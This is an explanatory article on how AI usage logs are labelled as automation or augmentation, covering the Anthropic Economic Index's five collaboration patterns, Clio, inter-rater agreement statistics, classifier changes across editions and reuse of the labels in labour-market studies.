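# Classifying human-AI interaction logs as automation or augmentation

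## What usage logs are and what automation and augmentation mean

Companies that run AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude keep usage logs, or transcripts. Each log records an exchange between a person and the AI system, including any actions the system took. Since 2025, several of these companies and some outside researchers have sorted logs by how the person and the AI divided the work. The two basic classes are automation, in which the AI carries out the task with little human involvement, and augmentation, in which the AI helps a person who continues to work on the task. People can't read millions of transcripts, so a language model labels each one.

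Economists want the shares of automation and augmentation as an early sign of how AI will affect jobs. People concerned with AI safety want to use the same labels to tell how far AI systems have taken over AI research, which is a much more demanding use.

### What a log holds and what it leaves out

A chat transcript records the person's messages and the system's replies in order, with a few details such as which model answered, but not what the person did outside the chat window. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) could not observe whether users pasted code into their own projects, checked facts elsewhere, or took a draft only as inspiration. This gap biases the count toward automation. Someone who asks once for a draft and then spends an hour rewriting it in a word processor leaves a log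 that looks like complete delegation. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured.

Agents leave a much fuller record. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files and running commands, and continue based on the results. A session is one continuous run of work with an agent. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 agent runs from public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Each log contains the prompt, the model's intermediate reasoning, every tool call (a command the model issues to another program) with its result, and the amount of text processed at each step. The average log has 45.6 tool calls. An analyst can see from these which files the agent opened, whether it ran the tests, and what it did when they failed.

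Even so, the logs contain little about the human side of the work. Richards and colleagues note that context, such as a file of standing instructions or the comment thread that started the run, is often missing from the session's record and hard to recover. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, gathered almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had installed a logging tool, but their data do not show the time people spent reading, reviewing or planning. The collection also leaves out sessions whose output the programmer threw away entirely, because the tool publishes a log only alongside saved code. They estimate that the average success rating, 73.2 out of 100, would drop to 58.6 if such abandoned sessions made up a fifth of the total and scored zero.

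Studies define "session" differently. Richards and colleagues count every new request to the agent as a session, while Baumann and colleagues count the whole conversation as one. If a programmer sends an agent back twice to fix its work, that is three sessions under the first definition and one under the second. The share of sessions in which nobody corrected the agent will therefore be higher under the narrower definition, even if people behaved the same way.

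### The economists' distinction

The terms "automation" and "augmentation" come from the economics of technology and work. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that machines replace people in some tasks and, by doing so, usually raise the value of the tasks that remain. In his example, the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers grew modestly, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers moved from counting cash to selling loans and credit cards. Not everyone gains, though. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see wages fall.

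Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, put the difference into a model. One way to represent technical progress is to suppose that it multiplies labour, as though each worker had become several. Under realistic assumptions this raises wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo think it a poor picture of automation. They line up all the tasks in the economy, from those where people have the least advantage over machines to those where they have the most, and let machines do everything up to a point *I*. Automation is then a rise in *I*: machines take over tasks that people used to do. Its effect on the wage *W* has two parts,

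d ln *W* / d*I* = (1/σ) · d ln *Y* / d*I* − *D*,

where *Y* is total output, σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and *D*, always positive, is the loss from displacement. Automation raises output, which pulls wages up, and it removes workers from tasks, which pushes them down. Wages suffer most from what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technologies, good enough to adopt but little better than the workers they replace. Labour's share of national income falls in every case.

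Handa and colleagues cite Autor for the distinction, but a label on a log describes only how the person and the AI interacted in one conversation. The transcript doesn't show wages, or whether the person's job afterwards contains more or less for a human to do. An analyst who has Claude reformat a table and then spends the afternoon interpreting it has automated a task and, in Autor's sense, benefited from a technology that complements their other work. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that automating a simple task can strengthen a person's abilities when the task is part of work that the person directs.

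### Who chose the goal, who chose the steps, who did the work

That concession matters most for research. A single label tends to merge three questions: who chose the goal, who chose the steps, and who carried them out. An invented session shows how much the answers can differ.

A researcher at an AI company notices that a small language model has become worse at arithmetic after further training. She suspects the learning rate, the setting that governs how far each training step changes the model. She tells an agent to train the model at three learning rates, three times each, on the same data, and to plot accuracy against training time. The agent writes the scripts, starts nine runs, repairs one that crashes and draws the plot. Accuracy falls at all three rates, so she stops suspecting the learning rate and decides to look at the data next.

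The researcher picked the question, designed the comparison and judged what the result meant. The agent's only real decision was how to repair the crashed run. Any sensible classifier would still label the interaction "automation", because the agent wrote all the code and ran every experiment.

Suppose her message had instead been "Arithmetic got worse after further training; find out why." The agent would choose which possible causes to test, in what order, and when to stop. Or suppose she had sent no message, and the agent was following a standing instruction to go through the week's results, pick whatever seemed most worth explaining and investigate it. The label would probably be the same in every case, though only this last one is fully AI-directed research, in which an AI system chooses the questions, the next steps and what counts as a result.

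| Version of the session | Chose the goal | Chose the steps | Did the work | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher specifies nine training runs | Person | Person | AI | Automation |
| Researcher asks the agent to find the cause | Person | AI | AI | Automation |
| Agent picks its own problem from the week's results | AI | AI | AI | Automation |
| Researcher asks a chatbot what to try next and runs each suggestion by hand | Person | AI | Person | Augmentation |

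The bottom row shows that the classification can be wrong in both directions. If a researcher does all the typing but the machine supplies every idea, the log will count as augmentation.

Real sessions also show that who writes the code is a bad guide to who is in charge. Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code in 41% of sessions. In the sessions run with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users still corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, at much the same rate whether the agent had written all of the code or none of it. Users exercised some of this control over the plan itself. Of the turns they cut short, 14.7% ended as the agent finished planning and was about to start work, although that step accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls. These programmers were early adopters of a new tool, and about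 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Who is in charge matters for AI safety because some proposals would slow or pause AI development once AI systems do or direct AI research, and several companies' safety policies contain similar thresholds. Applying these rules requires a way to tell when AI systems have reached that point. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for concern: people would understand and control the research less, and they would have less time to react to new capabilities. They judge that existing evidence is insufficient to measure the trend, and find that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

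Their report also usefully divides the work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprises and decide which ideas get computing power, while engineers write code, monitor runs and fix bugs. In the invented session, the agent took over the engineer's tasks and none of the scientist's. Toner and colleagues nonetheless decline to separate AI that augments researchers from AI that replaces them, arguing that real workflows mix the two. That is reasonable for a survey of the whole subject, but a rule that takes effect when AI *directs* research needs some such separation, even if workflows are mixed.

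### How a model labels a transcript

An analyst writes a question, a list of permitted answers and a definition of each. A program gives a language model a transcript followed by the question, and the model, acting as a classifier, returns one answer. The program repeats this for every transcript and counts the answers. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this, which also groups similar conversations, discards groups that come from too few accounts, and shows analysts only summaries, so that no employee has to read private chats.

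Handa and colleagues used Clio to sort conversations into five patterns of collaboration, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation. They also used it to match each conversation to an occupational task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which contains nearly 20,000 task descriptions. Different studies can use O\*NET as a common list of tasks to count against, but its entries are often vague and none cover work that AI has newly created.

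Small choices in a classifier's instructions affect its results. Baumann and colleagues had one classifier judge the purpose of a user's prompt from its text alone, while another used the preceding conversation to decide whether a prompt pushed back against the agent. The second classifier's instructions told it to favour pushback in doubtful cases when the prompt contained words such as "undo" or "broken". A different rule would have changed the percentage of prompts classified as pushback.

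### How people check the labels

One way to check a classifier is to test it on transcripts whose correct labels are known in advance. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics, and Clio sorted 94% of them correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. But topics are easier to recognise than how effort is split between the user and the AI, and artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones.

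The other check is hand validation, in which people examine a sample. Handa and colleagues judged that the model had chosen the best collaboration pattern in 90.7% of 150 conversations. Their raters assessed labels the model had already assigned, and it is easier to agree with an existing label than to choose the same one independently. Baumann and colleagues used a stricter design. Two people worked through ten examples together until they shared an understanding of the categories, labelled 90 more separately, then settled their disagreements. They tested each model against the 100 agreed labels.

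The plainest way to compare two raters is percentage agreement, the share of items to which both gave the same label. Its weakness is that raters can agree by luck, and they do so often when one label is common. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that chance agreement is calculated by multiplying the two raters' frequencies for each label and adding the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

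Suppose two people label 100 transcripts, and each calls 80 of them automation and 20 augmentation. They agree on 70 automation transcripts and 10 augmentation transcripts, so observed agreement is 0.80. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, they would both choose automation 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time and both choose augmentation 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, for a chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is poor despite the 80% agreement. If each had labeled half the transcripts automation and half augmentation, chance agreement would be 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

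Percent agreement and kappa can rank tasks in opposite orders. Baumann and colleagues' annotators agreed on the purpose of a prompt 75.6% of the time and on the type of user in a session 78.9% of the time, but kappa was higher for purpose (0.709) than for user type (0.662). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 16% of the time for purpose, which had seven categories, and 38% of the time for user type, which had four.

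A model may match human labels less often than human annotators match each other. Two annotators sorted prompts into four categories by whether and how the user pushed back, and they agreed on 88.9% of them (kappa 0.832). The model that Baumann and colleagues used on the full dataset, chosen partly because it was cheap to run, matched the final human labels on 67%. It matched on 79% when they reduced the question to whether the user had pushed back at all.

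## The first Anthropic Economic Index: five patterns of working with Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports and public datasets about the work people do with Claude. Handa and colleagues began the series in February 2025 with the study that introduced the five patterns of collaboration. They measured how people divided work with the model using a sample of one million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, dated 16 to 23 December 2024. The sample covers free and individual paid accounts and excludes business customers, including companies whose own software calls Claude directly.

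### One conversation, step by step

Suppose a charity employee has three overlapping lists of donors. She asks Claude for a script that merges them and removes duplicates. The script stops at a badly formatted date, so she pastes in the error message and Claude corrects the code. She does the same with a second error, and when the next version runs, she ends the conversation.

Her conversation then goes through Clio, which usually derives its categories from the conversations themselves. As Tamkin and colleagues explain, it converts a short description of each conversation into a list of numbers, then groups conversations whose numbers are similar. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes four models in this process. A small one reads every chat, answers set questions about it and removes personal details. Another produces the numbers, a larger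 one writes a summary of each group, and an auditing model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

For the index, Handa and colleagues kept this method but used each O\*NET task as a predefined category. This fixed list let them compare the use of Claude with the number of people employed in each occupation.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, first screens the charity employee's chat by answering yes or no to whether the conversation "possibly" involves an occupational task. The word "possibly" makes this a loose test, so many conversations pass. Handa and colleagues classed 23% of those that passed as unrelated to work and put coursework at 5 to 10%. They kept these conversations because most still matched an occupational task. Planning a holiday, for instance, matches the work of a travel agent.

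Claude then matches each conversation to an O\*NET task. The full task list is too long for one prompt, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange it as a tree with 12 broad headings, 474 narrower ones and 19,530 individual tasks at the bottom. Claude starts at the top and picks one option at each level. It might match the charity employee's chat to "Prepare, manipulate, and manage extensive databases." When several occupations share a task, each receives an equal fraction of its conversations.

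Matches at the lower levels are less reliable. Human raters who checked 150 conversations accepted 95.3% of the choices at the top level, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the bottom. Handa and colleagues also tried matching whole groups of similar conversations, rather than single conversations, to tasks. The two methods agreed closely on broad occupational categories, with correlations of at least 0.95, but for individual tasks the correlation fell as low as 0.47. Many O\*NET tasks are near-duplicates, so two sensible methods can choose different ones. The disagreement matters little for a chart of broad categories but a good deal to anyone who reuses the task-level figures.

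Separately, Claude reads the conversation again and gives it one of the five collaboration labels, which here should be "feedback loop". Clio then adds the conversation to the total for its task and pattern. A task appears in the results only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts matched it.

### The five patterns and the prompt behind them

The table gives each pattern's definition, close to the wording that the classifier sees, with an example adapted from Handa and colleagues.

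| Pattern | Definition | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The person hands over the whole task with minimal interaction | Asking Claude to put a technical document into a given format | Automation |
| Feedback loop | A back-and-forth in which the person mainly passes on feedback from the environment | Pasting in the error from a script, then the next error | Automation |
| Task iteration | A back-and-forth in which the person refines the AI's output | Asking for a marketing plan, then for concrete metrics in it | Augmentation |
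| Learning | The person wants understanding more than a finished task | Asking how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | The person uses the AI to check their own work | Asking whether the logic of a database query is right | Augmentation |

Handa and colleagues instruct the model to focus on how the person structures requests and engages with the assistant, and they print the full prompt in an appendix. If a conversation shows several patterns, the model must choose the most frequent. If it is unsure, it should answer "None", and they encourage it to do so "liberally". Before answering, it writes two or three sentences of reasoning.

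These instructions don't use the words "automation" or "augmentation". Claude assigns one of five labels, and the researchers then sort the labels into two groups. The split therefore depends on two separate judgements, and anyone with the five-way data can regroup the labels differently. The instructions also include no question about who chose the goal or who decided what to do next.

### Two borderline conversations

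In a variation on the charity employee's example, the script runs after the second error. She then asks Claude to put donors' surnames in a separate column, and after that to keep the more recent address wherever two conflict. The conversation now has two messages that pass on errors and two that refine the output. The classifier should choose the more frequent pattern, but the two are tied and the prompt has no rule for ties. One more error message would make the conversation a feedback loop, and therefore automation, while one more request about columns would make it task iteration, and therefore augmentation, even though in both cases she wanted a clean list of donors and Claude wrote all the code.

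A job applicant might paste in a cover letter, ask Claude whether it reads well and to fix anything that doesn't, and leave once Claude returns an improved letter. The applicant wrote the letter and asked for a check, which fits validation, but also handed over the rewriting in a single message, which fits directive. Handa and colleagues' summary of the patterns describes validation as "work verification and improvement", which would make this conversation augmentation. But the definition in the classifier's prompt mentions only checking and validating, so a model that follows it closely may well choose directive.

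The same problem affects research. The previous section described a researcher who asks a chatbot what to try next and runs each suggestion by hand, and gave augmentation as the likely label. That holds if the researcher discusses the suggestions or asks for explanations. If the researcher only reports each result and asks for the next step, the conversation better fits the definition of a feedback loop, which counts as automation. The chatbot supplies all the ideas in both versions, so the label would depend on how the researcher writes.

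### Why a feedback loop counts as automation

Handa and colleagues classify conversations by what the person contributes, which is very little in a feedback loop, even though the many turns can make it look like collaboration. The charity employee only copied the programming language's error messages from one window to another. Nearly all the feedback loops in the study involved coding and debugging of this kind.

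There is a good practical argument for counting feedback loops as automation. A coding agent can run the script itself, read the error and correct it, so the employee sends one message instead of three and her conversation becomes directive. If feedback loops counted as augmentation, her switch from a chatbot to an agent would register as a move from augmentation to automation, although she had only stopped copying and pasting.

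The argument against calling this automation is that she did more than copy and paste. She ran the code on real data, noticed that it had failed, and decided when the result was good enough. Anthropic (2025) conceded much of this in a follow-up study of 500,000 coding interactions from April 2025. It described feedback loops as Claude completing tasks with the help of human validation, even if the person only pastes errors back. It said the pattern "differs qualitatively from traditional automation" because a person still has to supervise. It also said the framework would probably need extending for agents.

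Counting feedback loops as automation has a large effect on the figures for coding. In the same study, feedback loops made up 21.3% of coding conversations on Claude.ai and 35.8% of those in Claude Code, and Anthropic reported automation at 49% and 79% respectively. If it had counted feedback loops as augmentation, it would have reported automation at 27.5% and 43.8%, and would have concluded that coders mostly collaborate with Claude Code rather than delegate to it.

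### The result and the hand check

Of the million conversations, Handa and colleagues classed 57% as augmentation and 43% as automation. These add up to 100%, so they exclude the conversations that Claude labelled "None". The balance has since shifted, and in January 2026 Anthropic put augmentation at just over half of conversations on Claude.ai.

Directive conversations were mostly writing tasks, such as business emails, and schoolwork, such as geometry problems. Task iteration was common in web design and in editing CVs and cover letters. Learning conversations covered subjects as varied as martial law, digestive health and programming small electronic devices. Validation was the smallest group, and almost all of it involved translations. Some of the "automation" in the headline figure is therefore students having their homework done, which is weak evidence about jobs.

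Editing outside the chat, which the logs miss, mainly affects directive conversations and could put the true share of augmentation above 57%.

In the hand check, 136 of 150 labels were correct, or 90.7%. With a random sample that small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. But the sample came entirely from conversations on which users had submitted feedback, because Anthropic's privacy rules let researchers read those, so it was not random. Handa and colleagues accept that these conversations probably differ from ordinary ones, but thought them a better test than public collections of chats. People who submit feedback may have had an unusually good or bad experience, and it is hard to guess whether that makes their conversations easier or harder to label.

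The check also gives only one overall figure, so it doesn't show which labels Claude got wrong in the other 14 cases. Labelling a directive conversation as a feedback loop doesn't change the 57 to 43 split, because both count as automation, but labelling a feedback loop as task iteration does, because task iteration counts as augmentation. The prompt separates feedback loops from task iteration only by whether the person is passing on outside results or refining the output, so confusion between these two patterns seems most likely to affect the split.

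### What the published table contains

Anthropic publishes the labels task by task on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. Each row gives an O\*NET task, the share of its conversations in each of the five patterns, and a sixth share called "filtered". *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filtered share covers conversations that Claude could not classify or that Anthropic could not disclose for privacy reasons.

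Many shares in the table are exactly zero, apparently because the 15-conversation minimum applies to each label within a task as well as to the task as a whole. For a task about natural therapies such as homeopathy, the shares are consistent with a total of 132 conversations: 85 learning, 26 directive, 15 task iteration and 6 filtered. Other rows follow the same pattern, and the smallest labelled groups have about 15 conversations. A zero for feedback loops may therefore mean that there were a dozen such conversations. For tasks with few conversations, the table shows only the most common pattern.

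### How others have reused the labels

Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used the index's data on 3,364 tasks to argue that AI mostly helps workers instead of replacing them. They count only directive conversations as automation, so they report 21.3% automation and 78.7% augmentation, with feedback loops (32.5%) as the largest kind of augmentation. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation too, which would raise the automation share of the same data to 53.8%. The table shows how much the result depends on this choice.

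| Data | Share of feedback loops | Automation, feedback loops included | Automation, feedback loops excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding conversations on Claude.ai, April 2025 | 21.3% | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| Claude Code conversations, April 2025 | 35.8% | 79.6% | 43.8% |
| Jadhav and Danve's task data | 32.5% | 53.8% | 21.3% |

A researcher could defend moving feedback loops for the reasons Anthropic concedes, but Jadhav and Danve don't make that case. They present their result as consistent with Handa and colleagues and say the index found that augmentation outweighs automation by about four to one. The published split is 57 to 43, or about 1.3 to one.

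Jadhav and Danve's figure of 32.5% for feedback loops is also hard to believe. It is higher than the share even among coding conversations on Claude.ai, where the pattern is most common, and the share is zero in most of the opening rows of the Hugging Face table. They describe these conversations as ones in which people "iteratively refine AI outputs", which is what task iteration means, so they may have confused the names of the two patterns. If so, their description is right, and automation's share would be between 21.3% and 37.6%, depending on how many of the conversations they do not itemise are feedback loops.

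Demirer and colleagues' theory concerns the order in which people do the steps of a job, and it predicts that firms will hand AI several neighbouring steps at once. To test it, they needed one label per task, so they labelled each task automation or augmentation, depending on which had more conversations. They ignored the filtered conversations and counted ties as automation.

A winner-takes-all rule discards a lot of information. The database task from the charity employee's conversation is one of the paper's own examples, with 48.23% augmentation and 47.87% automation. Those percentages fit 282 conversations, with 136 augmentation, 135 automation and 11 filtered, so the task is labeled augmentation. If her feedback loop had been in the sample, the two sides would have tied and the task would have been labeled automation. Another task, discussing insurance claims with clients, counts as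 augmentation because 45.45% of its conversations were learning, but the other 54.55% were filtered and could have followed any pattern.

For 1,066 of the 3,364 tasks, all conversations were filtered. Demirer and colleagues treat these tasks as manual, while noting that people did use AI for them. They call this choice conservative because it should make the patterns they are looking for harder to find.

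They also define the two terms differently. In their model, a step is augmented if a person verifies the AI's output and automated if the output goes straight into another AI step. Under these definitions, asking Claude to format a document and then reading the result is augmentation, but the index classifies it as automation. They recognise the mismatch, and their main analysis merges the two labels into a single measure of whether people use AI for a task at all. When they used the automation label alone as a robustness test, the effects were smaller and often not statistically significant.

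The most consequential reuse is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. They find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Older workers show no such gap.

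They then use the index to test whether the kind of AI use matters. For each occupation, they calculate the shares of related Claude conversations that the index labels as automation and as augmentation, and use these to estimate whether AI mainly substitutes for workers or complements them. They compare both shares, and overall use of Claude, with the change in each occupation's employment since November 2022. Among the youngest workers, an automation share one standard deviation higher is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. The difference is under 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and almost zero for those over 50. The augmentation share has no clear relationship with young workers' employment. The automation result is similar, at about 8 points, when they use later releases of the index.

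This is some evidence in favour of the labels. If they were mostly noise, the automation share would be unlikely to track employment this closely, or to do so mainly for young workers. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the declines. Their broader estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 to 9 points when they account for the share of workers with degrees. Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version of the study, accept that young workers are struggling but consider the diagnosis flawed.

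The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which tracks these figures on a public dashboard, describes automation more narrowly, as use in which people "fully delegate tasks". That fits directive conversations but not feedback loops, which the index also counts as automation even though the user has to keep returning to Claude. Since feedback loops are mostly debugging, they raise the automation share of programming jobs in particular. Repeating the comparison with the five patterns kept separate would show whether young workers' employment falls where people delegate outright, where they debug, or both.

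A harder problem is that the person in the chat is often not the worker whose occupation the conversation counts towards. Handa and colleagues note that some questions about nutrition come from dietitians and others from people who want to eat better. Both count towards dietitians. In the published table, the task of advising patients and families on nutrition and diet is 77% learning, and advising clients on investments and taxes is 70% learning. Many of those conversations probably come from people seeking advice for themselves. The index classifies them as augmentation, and the study of young workers uses a high augmentation share as a sign that AI complements the occupation. But when a client asks Claude instead of a tax adviser, Claude may well be replacing the adviser's work.

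## The later index reports: how the automation share changed and why

Anthropic has published five more editions of the index since the first study. The newest dates from June 2026, which Anthropic's index page still listed as its last update in mid-November. Since September 2025 the index has covered both chat on Claude.ai and use of Anthropic's API, the interface through which a company's own software sends requests to Claude, with or without a person present.

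### The shares, edition by edition

Most of the chat figures below come from Anthropic's summary of the series. Anthropic put the February 2026 shares in a chart, so the numbers for that month come from Business Data Solutions' notes on that edition, *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). A dash means that the edition's main text gives no figure.

| Edition | Conversations from | Product | Automation | Augmentation | Labelling model |
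|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 | Claude.ai | 43% (later 41%) | 57% (later 55%) | Claude 3.5 Haiku for screening |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Claude.ai | 42% | 55% | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Claude.ai | 49% | 47% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | API | 77% | 12% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | Claude.ai | 45% | 52% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
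| January 2026 | November 2025 | API | about 75% | – | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | Claude.ai | 44% | 53% | – |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | API | "decreased sharply" | rose slightly | – |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Chat, agents and API | – | – | – |

The first row has two sets of figures because Anthropic originally left out conversations that fitted none of the five patterns, and later counted them in the total. From August 2025 to February 2026, each sample held a million conversations or API records, and the Claude.ai samples covered about a week of use. With samples that large, sampling error is about a tenth of a percentage point. Every change in the table is bigger than that, but it can still be unrelated to how people behave.

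### How much of the August peak came from the classifier

In August 2025 automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai for the only time in the series. Directive conversations, in which the person hands over the whole task, had grown from 27% of the total in the first sample to 39%. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) suggested two causes in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. Better models may get a task right at the first attempt, so people need fewer follow-up messages, or people may have learned to trust Claude with complete tasks. The researchers thought that if models can do more, the workers who used to do those tasks are at risk, whereas if users are learning, the workers who adapt fastest stand to gain.

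According to a footnote, part of the increase came from a change in the labelling model, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4, between the two editions. Relabelling the August conversations with Sonnet 3.7 gave an automation share of 45% instead of 49%. Sonnet 3.7 had also labelled the March sample, where the share was 42%, so automation rose three points with the same classifier, and the change of classifier added the other four of the reported seven. The change probably also explains why automation appeared to overtake augmentation. By Sonnet 3.7's labels, augmentation was still ahead in August unless that model left more than a tenth of the conversations unlabelled.

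Some of the shift looks real. Appel and colleagues found more directive conversations across a wide range of occupations. The share of conversations about writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about fixing errors fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, which is consistent with people more often getting working code on the first try.

By November automation was back at 45%, and directive conversations had fallen to 32%. Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, had led people to work alongside Claude. But it had also changed the labelling model again, to Sonnet 4.5, and started to sample subscribers to its Max plan, whom Appel and colleagues had not included in August. Either change could have moved the share. This time Anthropic reported no rerun with the older model, and said only that the effects of switching models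 "tend to be modest".

The automation share was 41% in the first sample, 49% in August and 45% in November. Anthropic takes the net rise of four points as a sign of an underlying trend towards automation. There may well be such a trend, but these figures are weak evidence for it because the labelling model changed at least twice over that period. Relabelling a fixed set of old conversations with each new model would show how much of each change came from the classifier.

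### Work that leaves the chat window

Automation and augmentation are close to even on Claude.ai. In the API data, Appel and colleagues classed 77% of records as automation and 12% as augmentation. Automation was the larger group in 97% of tasks there, compared with 47% on Claude.ai. Companies use the API above all to write and repair code, but also to process invoices, sort email and write sales messages. About 5% of API traffic concerned developing and evaluating AI systems, the index's closest measure of AI research.

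Requests sent by programs are usually for a finished result, so a high automation share is expected. Anthropic's way of collecting the records probably raises it further. Each API record is a single request and its reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, with no link to the requests before and after. If a person asks Claude for five revisions through a company's own app, the revisions may therefore appear as several separate instructions. In chat, the classifier would have received the whole exchange and could have labeled it task iteration.

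Coding has been shifting from Claude.ai to the API. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, and rose from 44% to 46% of API records between August and November. By February 2026, Claude Code accounted for a large share of the sampled API traffic (Anthropic, 2026).

Coding conversations are more automated than average, so a decline in their share should lower the automation share in chat, but only slightly. Anthropic's coding study put automation at 49% of coding conversations on Claude.ai in April 2025, and the figure for all conversations was 42% a month earlier. If coding was 40% of the total, automation among the rest must have been about 37%. If coding then fell to 34% and nothing else changed, the overall automation share would fall from 42% to about 41.3%.

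The move matters far more for any figure that combines the products. Suppose that automation is 45% in chat and 77% in programmatic traffic, and that programmatic traffic makes up 30% of all use. The combined share is

0.70 × 45% + 0.30 × 77% = 54.6%.

Now let programmatic traffic grow to 60% of all use, while people in each product behave exactly as before:

0.40 × 45% + 0.60 × 77% = 64.2%.

The combined share has risen by 9.6 points, more than the full range of the chat series, though neither product's automation share has changed. It can rise even when both products become less automated. If chat fell to 42% and programmatic traffic to 75% during the same shift, the combined share would still rise, to 61.8%.

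Whether this counts as a real increase depends on the question. It does for an economist who wants to know how much work people hand over, because more work is passing through the more automated channel. It shouldn't count for someone who wants to know whether people have grown more willing to delegate a given task, since that requires separate figures for the two products. Anthropic reports the products separately and samples a million records from each regardless of actual volume, so an outsider can't calculate the combined share from the published data. The 30% and 60% figures above are invented.

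It is also unclear which unit to weight by. A chat conversation may have twenty messages, while an hour of work by an agent can produce hundreds of API records. Counting records would give agents most of the weight, and counting conversations or sessions would give them much less.

In its February 2026 figures, Anthropic reported that automation in the API data "decreased sharply" in the same months that Claude Code's share of that traffic grew. Coding with an agent involves handing over more work than most uses of Claude do, so the automation share should have risen. Augmentation in the API rose only slightly, so most of the lost automation share must have gone to records with no label. One plausible reason is that Claude Code splits a job into many small calls. A record in which the agent reads a file and decides to open another contains no person whose behaviour the classifier could describe.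 If that is the explanation, the growth in automated work lowered the measured automation share.

### Who is using Claude

The mix of users can also change the automation share. Appel and colleagues compared countries using an adoption index, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Israel scored 7 and India 0.27. Countries with low adoption use Claude more for coding, which makes up over half of use in India and about a third worldwide, so a direct comparison of countries' automation shares would partly measure differences in their tasks rather than in how people use Claude for the same task.

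To remove the effect of task mix, the researchers multiplied each task's worldwide automation rate by its share of the country's use and added up the products. The sum is the automation share the country would have if its people handled every task in the typical way. They then compared the remaining differences in automation with the differences in adoption that task mix also didn't explain. Where adoption was one unit higher than task mix predicted, automation was about 3.1 percentage points lower, and this relationship accounted for 39% of the remaining variation in automation between countries. So people in countries with heavy use hand over less, even when they bring the same kinds of task.

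Appel and colleagues called this "somewhat counter-intuitive" and guessed that the cause might be culture, economic conditions, or a tendency for each country's early adopters to automate more. The control for tasks is also rough. As Anthropic noted in its January report, a single O\*NET entry for debugging covers both fixing one small function and restructuring a whole codebase, and people in richer countries may be doing different work under the same entry.

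These figures also include some use that isn't ordinary work, and scripts run against a chat window count as automation. Utah had the second-highest adoption in the US, after the District of Columbia, and a much higher directive share than average. Appel and colleagues found signs that a notable fraction of its activity came from coordinated abuse, but concluded from further checks that this did not drive their results.

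Anthropic's March 2026 edition compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else, and the results go against the guess about early adopters. The shares below come from Business Data Solutions' notes, with the group totals added.

| Pattern | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
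| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| **Automation** | **49.8%** | **41.5%** |
| **Augmentation** | **50.2%** | **58.5%** |

Experienced users delegate less and refine more. They also succeed more often, by about five percentage points. The gap was three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and four when it also controlled for model, country and type of use. Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations had succeeded. It thinks people may learn to get more out of Claude with practice, but it accepts two other possible explanations. The first people to sign up may have already been more skilled, and those who got poor results may have left, so that only satisfied users remain in the data.

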